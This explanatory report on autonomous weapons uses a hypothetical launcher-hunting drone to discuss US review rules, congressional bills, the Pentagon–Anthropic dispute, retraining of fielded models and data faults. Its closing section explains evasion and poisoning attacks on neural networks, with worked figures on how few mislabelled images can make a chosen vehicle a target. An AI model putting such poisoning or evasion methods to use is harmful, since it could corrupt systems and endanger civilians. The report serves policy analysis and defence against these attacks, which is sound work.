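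These figures don't show that a machine would do better. A fair comparison would test people alone, a machine alone, and people with the machine on the same scenes, with the same time limit. The researchers would have to know for certain what each scene contained. They would count missed launchers as well as destroyed trucks, because a person or machine that never fired would destroy no trucks but miss every launcher. The scenes would also have to differ from those used to train the network.

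The launcher hunt shows how much the choice of comparison matters. The table below uses invented figures for the people and assumes that every attack succeeds.

| Who decides | Launchers destroyed | Trucks destroyed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An operator alone | 7 | 4 |
| The network alone | 6 | 2 |
| The network, with an operator who approves everything | 6 | 2 |
| The network, with an operator who rejects one launcher and one truck | 5 | 1 |
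| The network alone, on ten such roads | 60 | 20 |

The network makes half as many mistakes about trucks as the unaided operator, and a careful operator checking it halves them again but misses one more launcher. If automation lets the army search ten roads instead of one, the network's error rate per truck is still half the unaided operator's, but the army destroys five times as many trucks. An army that reported only the error rate would leave out this increase.

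Twenty drones with the same network can all make the same mistake about the same kind of truck, while twenty operators will probably be confused by different trucks. A test with one operator and one drone would not reveal this difference, so the comparison should also include whole fleets.

None of the experiments described here makes such a comparison. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues came fairly close, because some of their clips had no AI labels, but they did not test how well the AI decided by itself. Guns were also as common as harmless objects in their clips, whereas the launcher hunt has 200 trucks on the road for every launcher.

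## What governments require

Directive 3000.09 leaves a few senior officials to judge how often a weapon may attack the wrong target, and sets no limit itself. These officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

### Senior approval in the United States

*Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) separates this senior review from two checks that people often confuse with it: the legal review, which determines whether anyone could use a weapon lawfully, and testing, which establishes what the weapon can do. Every version of the launcher-hunting drone would need the legal review and the tests, but only some would need the senior review.

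The first senior review comes before formal development, which for most weapons begins after engineers finish a preliminary design. The Department of Defense requires approval from the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The second review comes before fielding, with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replacing the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

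In the first review, officials check designs and plans, including whether the design takes account of risks to people and things that are not targets. By the second, testers must have tried the weapon in realistic conditions, including against tricks an enemy might use, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. The army must also have a way to notice changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use.

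| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launcher-hunting drone that fires only if the operator approves | No | It is semi-autonomous and has no autonomous mode |
| The same drone with a 20-second veto | Yes | It is supervised, but it hunts launchers instead of defending something |
| The same drone with no stop command | Yes | It is autonomous and uses lethal force |
| A crewed ship's supervised gun, firing at incoming missiles | No | It defends people against objects that arrive too fast or in too large numbers |
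| A supervised gun that fires at people who approach a base | Yes | The exemption for defence covers only attacks on equipment |
| An autonomous jammer that disrupts enemy radars | No | Its force is neither lethal nor physical, and its targets are equipment |

Supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles from attacking equipment are exempt too.

These exemptions could tempt an army to stretch the word "defence". For example, it might argue that its supervised drone defends an American base by destroying enemy launchers that threaten the base. The drone should still need the review, because the exemption covers weapons that "intercept" attacks, and a drone that hits a launcher parked on a public road isn't intercepting anything. Its distance from the base wouldn't rule out the exemption, which expressly includes weapons that are not at the base they protect.

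The army also can't avoid the review by modifying an exempt weapon. If it adds a countdown to the drone that used to wait for an operator's approval, the semi-autonomous weapon becomes autonomous and needs both review approvals. An approved weapon needs them again if its software, mission, targets or surroundings change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Approval to hunt launchers on a closed military road should not cover a motorway, though the directive lets officials decide how big a change must be to require new approval.

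In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials who take part in the reviews can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review, but only that review. Other parts of the directive still require testing the weapon and checking its legality.

The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, reproduced in AGORA, now requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of issuing a waiver. A drone could therefore complete a ten-hour flight over the motorway four weeks before Congress learned that its review had been waived. The notice must describe the weapon and explain why the waiver was necessary and how long it will last. The directive does not limit how long a waiver can last.

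The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed any.

The directive also does not require a person in the loop, although the Pentagon sometimes claims that it does. In June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive an operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". Horowitz had complained about the same mistake a year earlier. The official may have meant only that a person always decides to use the weapon, which is also true of a landmine.

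### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. Wood and Hamilton still treated the 2023 review as current on 23 September, and no new text appears to have come out by early December, so the 2023 definitions are still the only public ones.

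The Pentagon could have made changes without telling the public. The law requires the Secretary of Defense to notify Congress's defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service, but that duty doesn't extend to the public. Trump also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum.

The memorandum gives few clues about what a new directive would contain. It calls for "controllable" AI, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. The drone with no stop command would fail this test if officials applied it to each flight, but might pass if they applied it to the whole fleet, because officers could study its images and ground the other drones. The memorandum also tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and officials trying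 to deploy quickly would probably prefer applying the test to the fleet.

In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz), Horowitz sees more continuity than change between Trump's memorandum and the Biden one it replaced, and considers an update reasonable given how fast the technology moves. He is less sure that people will trust the Trump White House to carry out a policy of responsible AI.

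Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, is more worried about the speed. In a letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent weapons from attacking American troops, and doubted that 90 days was enough time to study the danger. He also warned that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded system to cause an incident, so that an ally would bar the United States from its bases or airspace. An enemy could do this without defeating the drone, since making one local truck look like a launcher might be enough.

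Wood and Hamilton doubt that cutting paperwork would save much time, because it wouldn't shorten testing. Testing a machine-learning system can take longer than its maker needs to produce the next version. They suggest placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies to find problems during development rather than at the end. An adviser might notice early, for example, that a drone has no way to limit its search area. But companies could choose when to consult these advisers and could ignore awkward advice, so someone independent would still have to do the final review.

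### Target lists and the bills in Congress

The directive covers weapons, so it does not apply to a program that only recommends targets. Yet much of the American military's recent use of AI seems to involve such programs. Anthropic's model Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran, according to NOTUS. Early in the war, American forces mistakenly hit a girls' school that they had labelled as a military facility, reportedly because their data were out of date.

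The report does not establish that an AI system picked the school, and an officer using the same outdated record could have made the same mistake. But even a perfect review of the missile would not have prevented the mistake, because the error was in the information about the target.

Some members of Congress want to close this gap. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would direct the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The directive could then cover the unarmed version of the launcher hunt, in which a program lists suspected launchers for officers at a headquarters.

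The Pentagon has revised its doctrine on choosing targets. According to a summary in Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), Bloomberg examined internal documents and reported in June 2026 that the Pentagon expected AI to have a more important role in future. This does not establish the claim in the Russian outlet's headline that the Pentagon will entrust AI with the choice of targets. A larger role could just mean that software prepares longer lists for officers to choose from, and a second-hand summary is weak evidence for anything more.

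The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the bill focuses on weapons. It would write the existing senior review into law and specify some of what "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

| The committee's proposal | What it could mean for the launcher hunt |
| --- | --- |
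| Operators can supervise a system and intervene or end its operation | The drone with no stop command would probably fail |
| A fail-safe lets people take manual control | An operator could take over the drone, at least while the radio works |
| The system keeps records of the data and logic behind target selection | Investigators could find out what a truck scored and whether anyone approved the attack |
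| The Pentagon keeps a store of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | The army would record the truck that an operator saved as well as the one that a drone hit |

The committee would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It left out a separate proposal to ban AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons.

If the supervision rule is as strict as it looks, it would go well beyond the directive, which allows an unsupervised weapon once the right officials have approved it. It would also be odd for this committee, which urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. One of the main reasons to want an autonomous weapon is that it can work where the enemy jams the radio and nobody can supervise it. A lawyer might argue that a timer that ends the search counts as a way to stop the weapon, in which case the committee's wording would permit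 much the same weapons as the directive.

The store of near misses may be the most useful of these ideas. If an army records every alert its operators reject and later finds out what each vehicle was, it can learn how often people catch a machine's mistakes in real use, which the experiments on automation bias can't measure. The committee also wants the Pentagon's operational test office to make sure that weapons work against a realistic enemy, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds, which could leave too few testers to do this well.

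These were still proposals in June. The U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) went on the Senate calendar on 15 June, and NOTUS reported later that month that it had not yet reached the floor.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A company that supplies the military can also try to set limits through its contract. Anthropic, which makes Claude, wanted to keep two limits, which barred the military from using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon's new policy required suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association. Anthropic refused to drop the limits.

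Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said the department had no interest in either of the forbidden uses but wanted permission for "all lawful purposes" so that Anthropic could not jeopardise critical operations and put troops at risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that current AI was not reliable enough to power weapons without endangering soldiers and civilians, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could now do. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported both statements.

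On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar defence contractors from working with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

Courts have disagreed about this. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), describes two designations under different laws. In August, a federal court in California found one to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, an appeals court upheld the other two to one, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. That ruling still stood in mid-November, though Anthropic had asked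 the full court to rehear the case.

Neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic said it wanted to put Claude in an autonomous weapon at the time, and the Pentagon's directive would normally have required a senior review first. They disagreed about who could change the limits on such use. The Pentagon can rewrite its directive or waive a review without consulting a supplier, but it would have needed Anthropic's consent to use Claude in ways the contract didn't allow.

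Both sides have a reasonable case. Military commanders answer to an elected government and a company does not, so it is strange for a company to decide which lawful operations commanders may carry out. But a supplier may know better than its customer where its product is likely to fail, and companies in other industries often restrict how customers use what they sell. Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, thinks Congress should set the limits. Neither the Pentagon nor a supplier could then change them alone.

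Trump's memorandum settled part of the argument in the government's favour by requiring agencies to make sure that no company can disable a military AI system, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year.

The rule on modification has a safety benefit, whatever one thinks of the dispute. If a supplier could change the drone's neural network without telling anyone, the army's test results would be for a network the drone no longer used.

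### Britain and the talks in Geneva

The British government says it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. Whether this is stricter than the American position depends on what counts as human control. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person could provide this involvement by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting the limits within which it operates.

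Under the second option, a British commander could perhaps set the launcher-hunting drone's area, duration and type of target, then let it attack with nobody watching. The Pentagon would call that drone autonomous and send it to a senior review. The British could say it was not fully autonomous because a person had been involved. A House of Lords committee recommended in 2023 that the government adopt a definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined, so it is hard to know what Britain has promised not to build.

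Any international rule would have to reconcile these differences. The UN expert group meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Under the group's drafts, states would not use autonomous weapons that can't comply with the laws of war. They would restrict other autonomous weapons, for instance by limiting what the weapons attack, where and for how long, and people would have to keep the "control and human judgment" that delegates had argued about for months.

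The drone with no stop command would probably fall into the second group. A commander might be able to use it lawfully on an empty military road, so the drafts would not ban it outright. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to go further and ban weapons whose effects their users can't sufficiently predict.

The Geneva review conference ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, but it did extend the talks. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a few governments can block what all the others support. About 30 countries have called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service.

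Countries that want a treaty could negotiate it outside the convention. They did so for landmines in the 1990s and for cluster munitions in the 2000s, after talks under the convention had disappointed them. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties. If they also stayed out of a ban on autonomous weapons, the ban could still put some pressure on them, but it would not bind the countries most likely to build such weapons in large numbers.

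### What the United States and China said

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while according to the Chinese account the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

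Even in writing, Bessent's version would allow very different degrees of human oversight. It would cover both a commander who sends the drone out for ten hours and an operator who checks every truck, because each is involved in a military decision. Accepting it would not require Chinese diplomats to change their narrow definition of an unacceptable weapon or American officials to change the directive.

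An earlier agreement between the United States and China was narrower and clearer. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its account of the meeting. The agreement does not cover non-nuclear weapons such as small armed drones.

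## Frozen models, retraining and learning in operation

When officials approve a weapon, they approve the software it has at the time. The launcher-hunting drone's neural network has not changed since its training ended. The drone films about 2,000 vehicles a week, and people later identify some of them. The army could use those images to improve the network.

### Five arrangements

A frozen model is a trained model whose parameters do not change while it is in use. Learning in operation means changing a fielded model's parameters or stored memory with data gathered during use. An army can do this in at least four ways.

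| Arrangement | What changes, and when | In the launcher hunt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen model | Nothing | The drone flies in December with the network that the army tested in June |
| Periodic retraining at a base | The parameters, between flights | Every Sunday, analysts label the week's images, retrain the network and load it onto the drone |
| Continuous updating on the device | The parameters, during flight | The drone adjusts its own network after each decision by the operator |
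| Shared updating across a fleet (federated learning) | The parameters of every drone, whenever a server combines their updates | Each of 20 drones trains on its own images, and every night all 20 receive the average result |
| Language-model agent with a memory | Stored notes, whenever the agent writes one | A program at headquarters takes notes on past searches and uses them to suggest new ones |

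With periodic retraining, the drone still uses a frozen model on every flight. The network changes only on Sundays, when analysts have time to review images and discard bad ones.

Continuous updating removes that chance. It also makes identical drones diverge. After a week of flying over different roads, two of them could score the same truck differently, and the army would have tested neither version.

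In federated learning, each drone keeps its images and sends only its changed parameters to a server, which averages them, usually giving more weight to drones with more images. If a drone with 300 images arrives at 1.2 for some parameter and a drone with 100 images arrives at 1.6, the shared value is (300 × 1.2 + 100 × 1.6) / 400 = 1.3. This keeps secret footage off the network and needs less radio capacity, as Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* explains. But nobody at the server can see that an image labelled "launcher" shows a lorry full of pipes.

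A language-model agent is a program that uses a model like the one behind a chatbot to carry out a task in many steps. Suppose the agent at headquarters stores the note "lorries leaving the quarry after dark carried rockets". A week later the software adds this note to the model's input, and the agent suggests sending more drones to the quarry. The model's parameters are the same as before, so an inspector who checked only those would conclude that nothing had changed. An officer can read and delete a note, which is impossible with a lesson spread over millions of parameters. But there may be thousands of notes, some of them based on the one the officer deleted.

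The American military wants agents of this general kind. The *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, includes a project to develop agents that would manage battles and support decisions. It does not specify whether they will have a memory. It also calls for the latest commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release, so if an agent keeps notes, they could easily outlast the model that wrote them.

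### What one update does

The rule for changing parameters in the field is the same as in the original training, except that it uses new data:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient of the error on the latest data

The error is the same loss function used in the original training, the gradient is how steeply the error rises as each parameter increases, and the learning rate sets how large a step each update takes. The "latest data" can mean a month of images or a single image of a truck.

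A toy network with one parameter, *w*, is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose every vehicle with a long cylinder on its back scores *s* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*w*)), and *w* is 1.6. A lorry carrying pipes then scores 0.83 and sets off an alert. The operator refuses the attack, and the software records "truck". With the penalty from the original training, the gradient here is just the score minus the right answer, which is 1 for a launcher and 0 for a truck. If the learning rate is 0.5, the new parameter is

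1.6 − 0.5 × (0.83 − 0) ≈ 1.18

The next such lorry scores 0.77, which is below the threshold of 0.8, so the drone ignores it. If the operator had wrongly approved the attack and the software had recorded "launcher", the parameter would have risen to about 1.68 and the next lorry would have scored 0.84.

At this learning rate, a single refusal removes a whole kind of vehicle from the operator's screen, whereas at a rate of 0.01 it would take about 27. An army that wants its drones to adapt after a handful of examples therefore has to accept that equally few wrong labels can change what they detect.

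### Catastrophic forgetting

The correct label in this example also lowered the score of a real launcher with its tubes showing, because that launcher has a long cylinder on its back too. Its score has fallen from 0.83 to 0.77, and the drone now misses it.

This is a crude case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old ability while learning from new data. The rule counts only errors on the latest data, so it does not penalise a change that makes the network worse at something else. A real network has millions of parameters and could learn to tell pipes from rocket tubes. But if the latest images contain no launchers, that solution scores no better under the rule than one that ruins the network's ability to detect launchers.

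Forgetting can stay hidden for months. Suppose the enemy switches from green tarpaulins to white sheets to cover its launchers in winter, and the drone's network keeps training on snowy scenes until March. When the green tarpaulins return in April, the network may no longer recognise launchers that it detected easily in the autumn.

The usual remedy is to mix old images with the new ones. If the toy network trains on the lorry and an old picture of a launcher together, the two gradients are 0.83 and −0.17, which average 0.33. The parameter falls only to 1.43, and both vehicles score 0.81. The drone still detects the launcher, but it also still flags the lorry, because one parameter can't separate them. Engineers can also limit how much the parameters that matter most for the old task can change, though this slows new learning. One good reason to retrain at the base is that it can store millions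 of old images, while a small drone may have room for very few.

### Where the labels come from

An update needs labels, and the vehicles on a road don't come with any.

The easiest source of labels is the operator. The software can record every approval as "launcher" and every refusal as "truck". But an operator with automation bias approves an attack because the score is high, so the label only repeats the score. Refusals can also produce wrong labels. If the operator spares a real launcher because a bus is next to it, the software records "truck", and the network learns to ignore launchers. The army could ask operators for their reasons, which would take a few seconds per alert. With the supervised version of the drone, the countdown may expire without any decision from the operator, and somebody has to choose whether to record that as "launcher".

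Damage reports arrive later and can draw on better evidence. Rockets flying out of a burning vehicle are a strong sign that it was a launcher. An explosion alone is a weaker sign, because fuel tankers explode too. A unit that has just used an expensive missile also has a reason to report that it hit the right target. These reports cover only vehicles that the army attacked. In the invented week, those are at most eight of the 2,010 vehicles and include none of the four launchers that the network missed.

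The third source is the model's own confident guesses, which require no human input. The software might treat every guess that scores above 0.95 as correct and train on it. This can help a network adapt to a gradual change, such as a road getting muddier, but only if its confident guesses are nearly always right. Shaya's radar network usually misidentified vehicles missing from its training data as ones it had seen. Training on such a guess raises the network's score for the wrong vehicle.

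In Ukraine, much of the labelling is done by hand, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The Ministry of Defence did not have enough staff, so volunteers and private companies labelled drone footage under written standards. Operators watching live video also log tank positions and destroyed vehicles. Labels from people with time to study a picture are probably better than those from a hurried operator. But the ministry's team also built models to help with the labelling, and people can trust a suggested label too readily when checking it, as they can with a suggested target.

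### Why armies want fast updates

A recogniser can become obsolete within weeks. At the start of Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, the Ukrainian team trained models on footage from fixed cameras along major roads, where many Russian vehicles were moving. When Russian forces withdrew from the north, the traffic stopped and those models became mostly useless. The team had to start again with drone footage, in which vehicles appeared at different sizes and angles.

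Both armies also deliberately mislead each other with inflatable tanks, false artillery positions and camouflage, and CSIS reports that Ukrainian engineers frequently retrain their models in response. New jamming increases the need for retraining, because a drone that loses contact with its operator has to rely on its onboard recognition model.

The Pentagon's strategy makes speed a general principle, calling for "pushing updates faster than the enemy can adapt" and asserting that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This trade-off is easier to accept for software that summarises documents than for software that picks out trucks to attack.

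The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons is more cautious. It requires quick reprogramming, but also appropriate testing of any change made after the first operational tests, to make sure that safety features still work. A drone that updated itself after every decision probably could not meet this requirement, since its network would change eight times in the invented week, each time in the air.

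### How Ukraine retrains its models

Most of the public evidence on military retraining comes from Ukraine, where models are retrained on secure platforms, not aboard the weapons. One platform, Avengers Labs, holds 5 million labelled battlefield frames, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. Most of the frames come from DELTA, the military's digital combat system, and the ministry keeps adding more. A second platform, Brave1 Dataroom, offers ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets, such as the Shahed attack drones that Russia uses. The ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* reports that more than 100 companies have access to it.

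Developers rarely train a model from scratch. Breaking Defense (2025) describes them retraining free, open-source models on classified battle data, often for one sector of the front and one type of drone. Small specialised models fit on cheap chips, and the ministry's team found them much more accurate on drone footage than a single large model. They are presumably also more likely to perform poorly when conditions change. A model trained to recognise launchers in one wooded sector might do badly as soon as the army moved the drone to open fields.

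The clearest account of a complete retraining cycle is of Zvook, a network of microphones that detects drones and missiles by their sound across about 20,000 square kilometres of Ukraine. When a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train the model, and then upgrades all the stations remotely. This is periodic retraining, because the stations collect sounds but do not train themselves. A week is very fast for weapons development, but the stations cannot recognise the new drone until they are upgraded.

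Secrecy slows the cycle for Ukraine's allies. In September 2026 Britain arranged for up to a dozen of its companies to use Avengers Labs, according to *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026). The companies can't download the images. To protect its troops, Ukraine also anonymises the data and releases them after a delay, so a model trained on them will always be somewhat behind current conditions at the front.

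It is harder to tell how much this retraining improves the models. In August 2026 the ministry announced that a detector trained on the Avengers data found 70% of enemy targets in real time and processed more than 100,000 video streams a month. But the ministry had already reported about 70% in 2025, according to UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?*. The detector may have improved enough to keep pace with better Russian camouflage, or the ministry may have repeated an old figure. The August announcement also gives no false-alarm rate.

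Retrained models can be used in weapons with different levels of autonomy. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence lists two common uses. In one, an operator picks a target and the drone steers itself at the end of its flight, which makes it semi-autonomous. In the other, the drone enters a set area, detects a target by itself and acts on its "mission logic". This drone is autonomous if that logic lets it attack without approval.

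### Claims that weapons learn in flight

There is much less evidence for learning during a flight. The strongest claim concerns a trial in England in April 2023 by AUKUS, a security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023) lists "live retraining at the edge of models in flight" among several world firsts. "The edge" means on or near the device that uses the model. Janes (2023) reports that the teams modified their models in flight to add new targets.

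So the parameters probably changed while the drones were in the air. But this was a reconnaissance trial, and neither account makes clear whether the drones trained the model themselves or received a new one from people on the ground. In a later trial, an AUKUS team retrained the AI and loaded it onto the drones, as The Engineer's *AUKUS demonstrates military autonomy and AI sensing systems* reports.

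Defence Blog describes a partnership between AI Verse, a French company that makes computer-generated training images, and Scaleout, a Swedish company that develops federated learning. The companies aim to keep improving models in the field, but the article's headline goes further, referring to AI that "learns itself in combat". Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025) quotes Scaleout's Hellander as saying that new threats require models "that can be adapted in real time". That may be true, but Scaleout sells this technology, and the statement is not evidence that any weapon uses it in combat.

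CSIS also writes that machine learning allows a system to "learn from each operation". But it says the AI on Ukrainian drones does only basic recognition and tracking, and that with Zvook, people collect the data and send out the new version.

Some claims of learning may describe only ordinary adjustment. A drone that chases a swerving truck recalculates the truck's position many times a second. The V-BAT, an American reconnaissance drone tested in Ukraine, combines readings from several sensors to work out where it is without GPS. Both drones respond to new data, but their models' parameters can stay fixed throughout, so the next flight can start with the same model.

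An investigator could check whether a recovered drone's model learned in flight by comparing its parameters with those its users loaded before launch. If the parameters match, it did not. The original file would be hard to get, because only the drone's makers and users are likely to have it.

The launcher-hunting drone would gain little from learning in flight anyway. Its operator makes eight decisions a week, which is very little data about a new kind of camouflage. At the base, analysts could pool the images from 20 drones and label vehicles that never set off an alert, including some of the launchers the network missed.

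## Accidental faults, deception and poisoning

Data corruption is any fault, intended or not, in the data that a system learns from or acts on. If an army retrains a drone's network every week, the images the drone records one week affect what it attacks the next, and some of those images will be misleading.

Faults differ in whether someone caused them deliberately and in whether they affect the model while it learns or while it is in use.

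| | While the model learns | While the model is in use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accidental | An analyst labels a lorry carrying pipes "launcher" | Dust on the lens hides a launcher's tubes |
| Deliberate | The enemy gets misleading images into the training set (poisoning) | The enemy disguises a launcher as a lorry (evasion) |

How far the damage spreads depends on when the corrupted data enters the system. A blurred image can spoil one decision, but if it enters the training set with a wrong label, it changes the network's parameters and can affect every later flight.

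The army can rely on its tests more when faults are accidental than when an enemy causes them deliberately. In the hypothetical week, the drone missed four of ten launchers. If the causes were accidental, such as rain or an awkward angle, the army can expect the drone to miss about 40% next week too. But if the enemy finds out what hid those four launchers, it can hide all ten in the same way.

### Faults that nobody intended

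*Known Unknowns*, Holland Michel's 2021 report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), explains that an autonomous system needs data that are complete, relevant, accurate and similar to the data its makers used to develop and test it. Such data are hard to get in war. Dust, smoke and vibration can obscure or damage equipment, as Law in Action's *Smart Weapons Who Make Many Mistakes* notes. Suppose vibration loosens the drone's camera, and a launcher's tubes blur into one warm block that scores 0.6. The drone raises no alert, and the operator has no reason to suspect a fault, because ordinary trucks don't raise alerts either.

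A working sensor can mislead too. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. OODA Loop's *AI Accidents Framework from the Georgetown University CSET* (2021) calls this a classic false positive. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report a false alarm.

Wrong labels do their damage during training, and how much they do depends on which vehicles they affect. Suppose a share *q* of the pictures of one kind of vehicle have the label "launcher". With the penalty from the drone's original training, the average loss on those pictures is

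−*q* ln(*s*) − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *s*)

which is lowest when the score *s* equals *q*. If analysts mislabel 5% of all trucks at random, training pushes the trucks' scores towards 0.05, far below the threshold of 0.8. If they mislabel nine in ten pictures of lorries carrying pipes, those lorries will score about 0.9 and the drone will flag them. A training set can therefore have very few wrong labels overall and still put one kind of driver in great danger. Real networks don't fit their labels this neatly, but they can fail in the same way.

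Drift is a change in the world that makes past training data a worse guide to current conditions. It made some Ukrainian models mostly useless when Russian vehicles left the northern roads in 2022. The old images and labels were all still correct, so checking them would not have revealed the problem.

Holland Michel calls the resulting failures "known unknowns", because people know they will happen but can't predict them exactly. In a UNIDIR press release, he described the ways autonomous systems fail as "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Unforeseeable" is too strong for some faults, because the army can foresee that snow will confuse a network trained in summer, even if it can't say which truck the drone will misidentify.

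Weapons that attack people could depend on data that are even harder to check. Privacy International's *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* warns that such systems may combine military data with biometric, commercial and social-media data. An army that buys a commercial database of addresses may not know how many are out of date.

### Evasion

Deliberate faults have standard definitions. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks on AI by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by when the attack happens. It does not cover accidental flaws.

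In an evasion attack, someone makes a trained model give the wrong answer by altering its input, without changing the model itself. In one experiment that Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers made a road-sign recogniser misread signs by putting black and white stickers on them. A physical disguise like this is harder to design than a change to a digital image, because it has to work from different distances and angles and in different light.

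An attacker who knows everything about a network can calculate such a pattern. Someone who can only submit images and see the answers can also find one, typically with fewer than 1,000 attempts in recent research. A launcher crew can't normally send the drone 1,000 test pictures. But drones crash, and a captured one might give the enemy the complete network. The enemy could also design a pattern against a similar network and hope it works on the drone's. That would be easier if the army had started from an open-source model, as many Ukrainian developers do, because the enemy could download the same one.

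Real attackers often use much cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial program that looks for fraudulent web pages. Among 4,600 pages that its image recogniser had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to deceive it, using simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring. Covering rocket tubes with a tarpaulin works the same way, and a crew can do it without knowing that the drone has a neural network.

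Armies were deceiving automated sensors long before neural networks became common. During the Vietnam War, American forces tried to attack North Vietnamese supply lines by using computers to process signals from sensors in the jungles of Laos. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the project as mildly successful at best and easily spoofed by the enemy.

### Poisoning

Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data a model learns from. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish availability attacks, which make a model worse at everything, from targeted poisoning, which changes its answers on a few chosen examples. In an early availability attack, researchers filled spam emails with words from legitimate ones. A filter trained on them began to block legitimate emails too, which would eventually lead people to switch it off.

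Lowering a model's general accuracy usually requires access to more data. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes an attacker who can add a set Δ of at most *ε* corrupted examples to the training set *D*, producing *D*′ = *D* ∪ Δ. The attacker tries to cause as much error as possible while keeping *D*′ close enough to *D* to pass the defender's checks.

Suppose the launcher hunt has 10,000 training images. Of these, 8,000 show civilian trucks, but only 10 show trucks carrying pipes. If the enemy adds 40 more pictures of pipe trucks labelled "launcher", then 40 of the 50 have the wrong label. By the formula above, pipe trucks will now score 0.8 and set off alerts, although the enemy has added only 0.4% to the collection. To do the same to every kind of truck, the enemy would have to add 32,000 pictures, more than three times the original collection.

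An enemy who cannot choose the labels could still attempt a clean-label attack, in which the attacker supplies the examples and somebody else labels them. For instance, the enemy could control what the drone films and leave the army's analysts to label the footage. Most research on targeted poisoning assumes that the attacker does not control the labels, because the attack is easy for anyone who does. Researchers have reported high average success rates, but *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) argues that these averages hide how hard each individual target is to attack. An enemy who wants to hide a particular launcher needs to know whether that launcher is an easy case.

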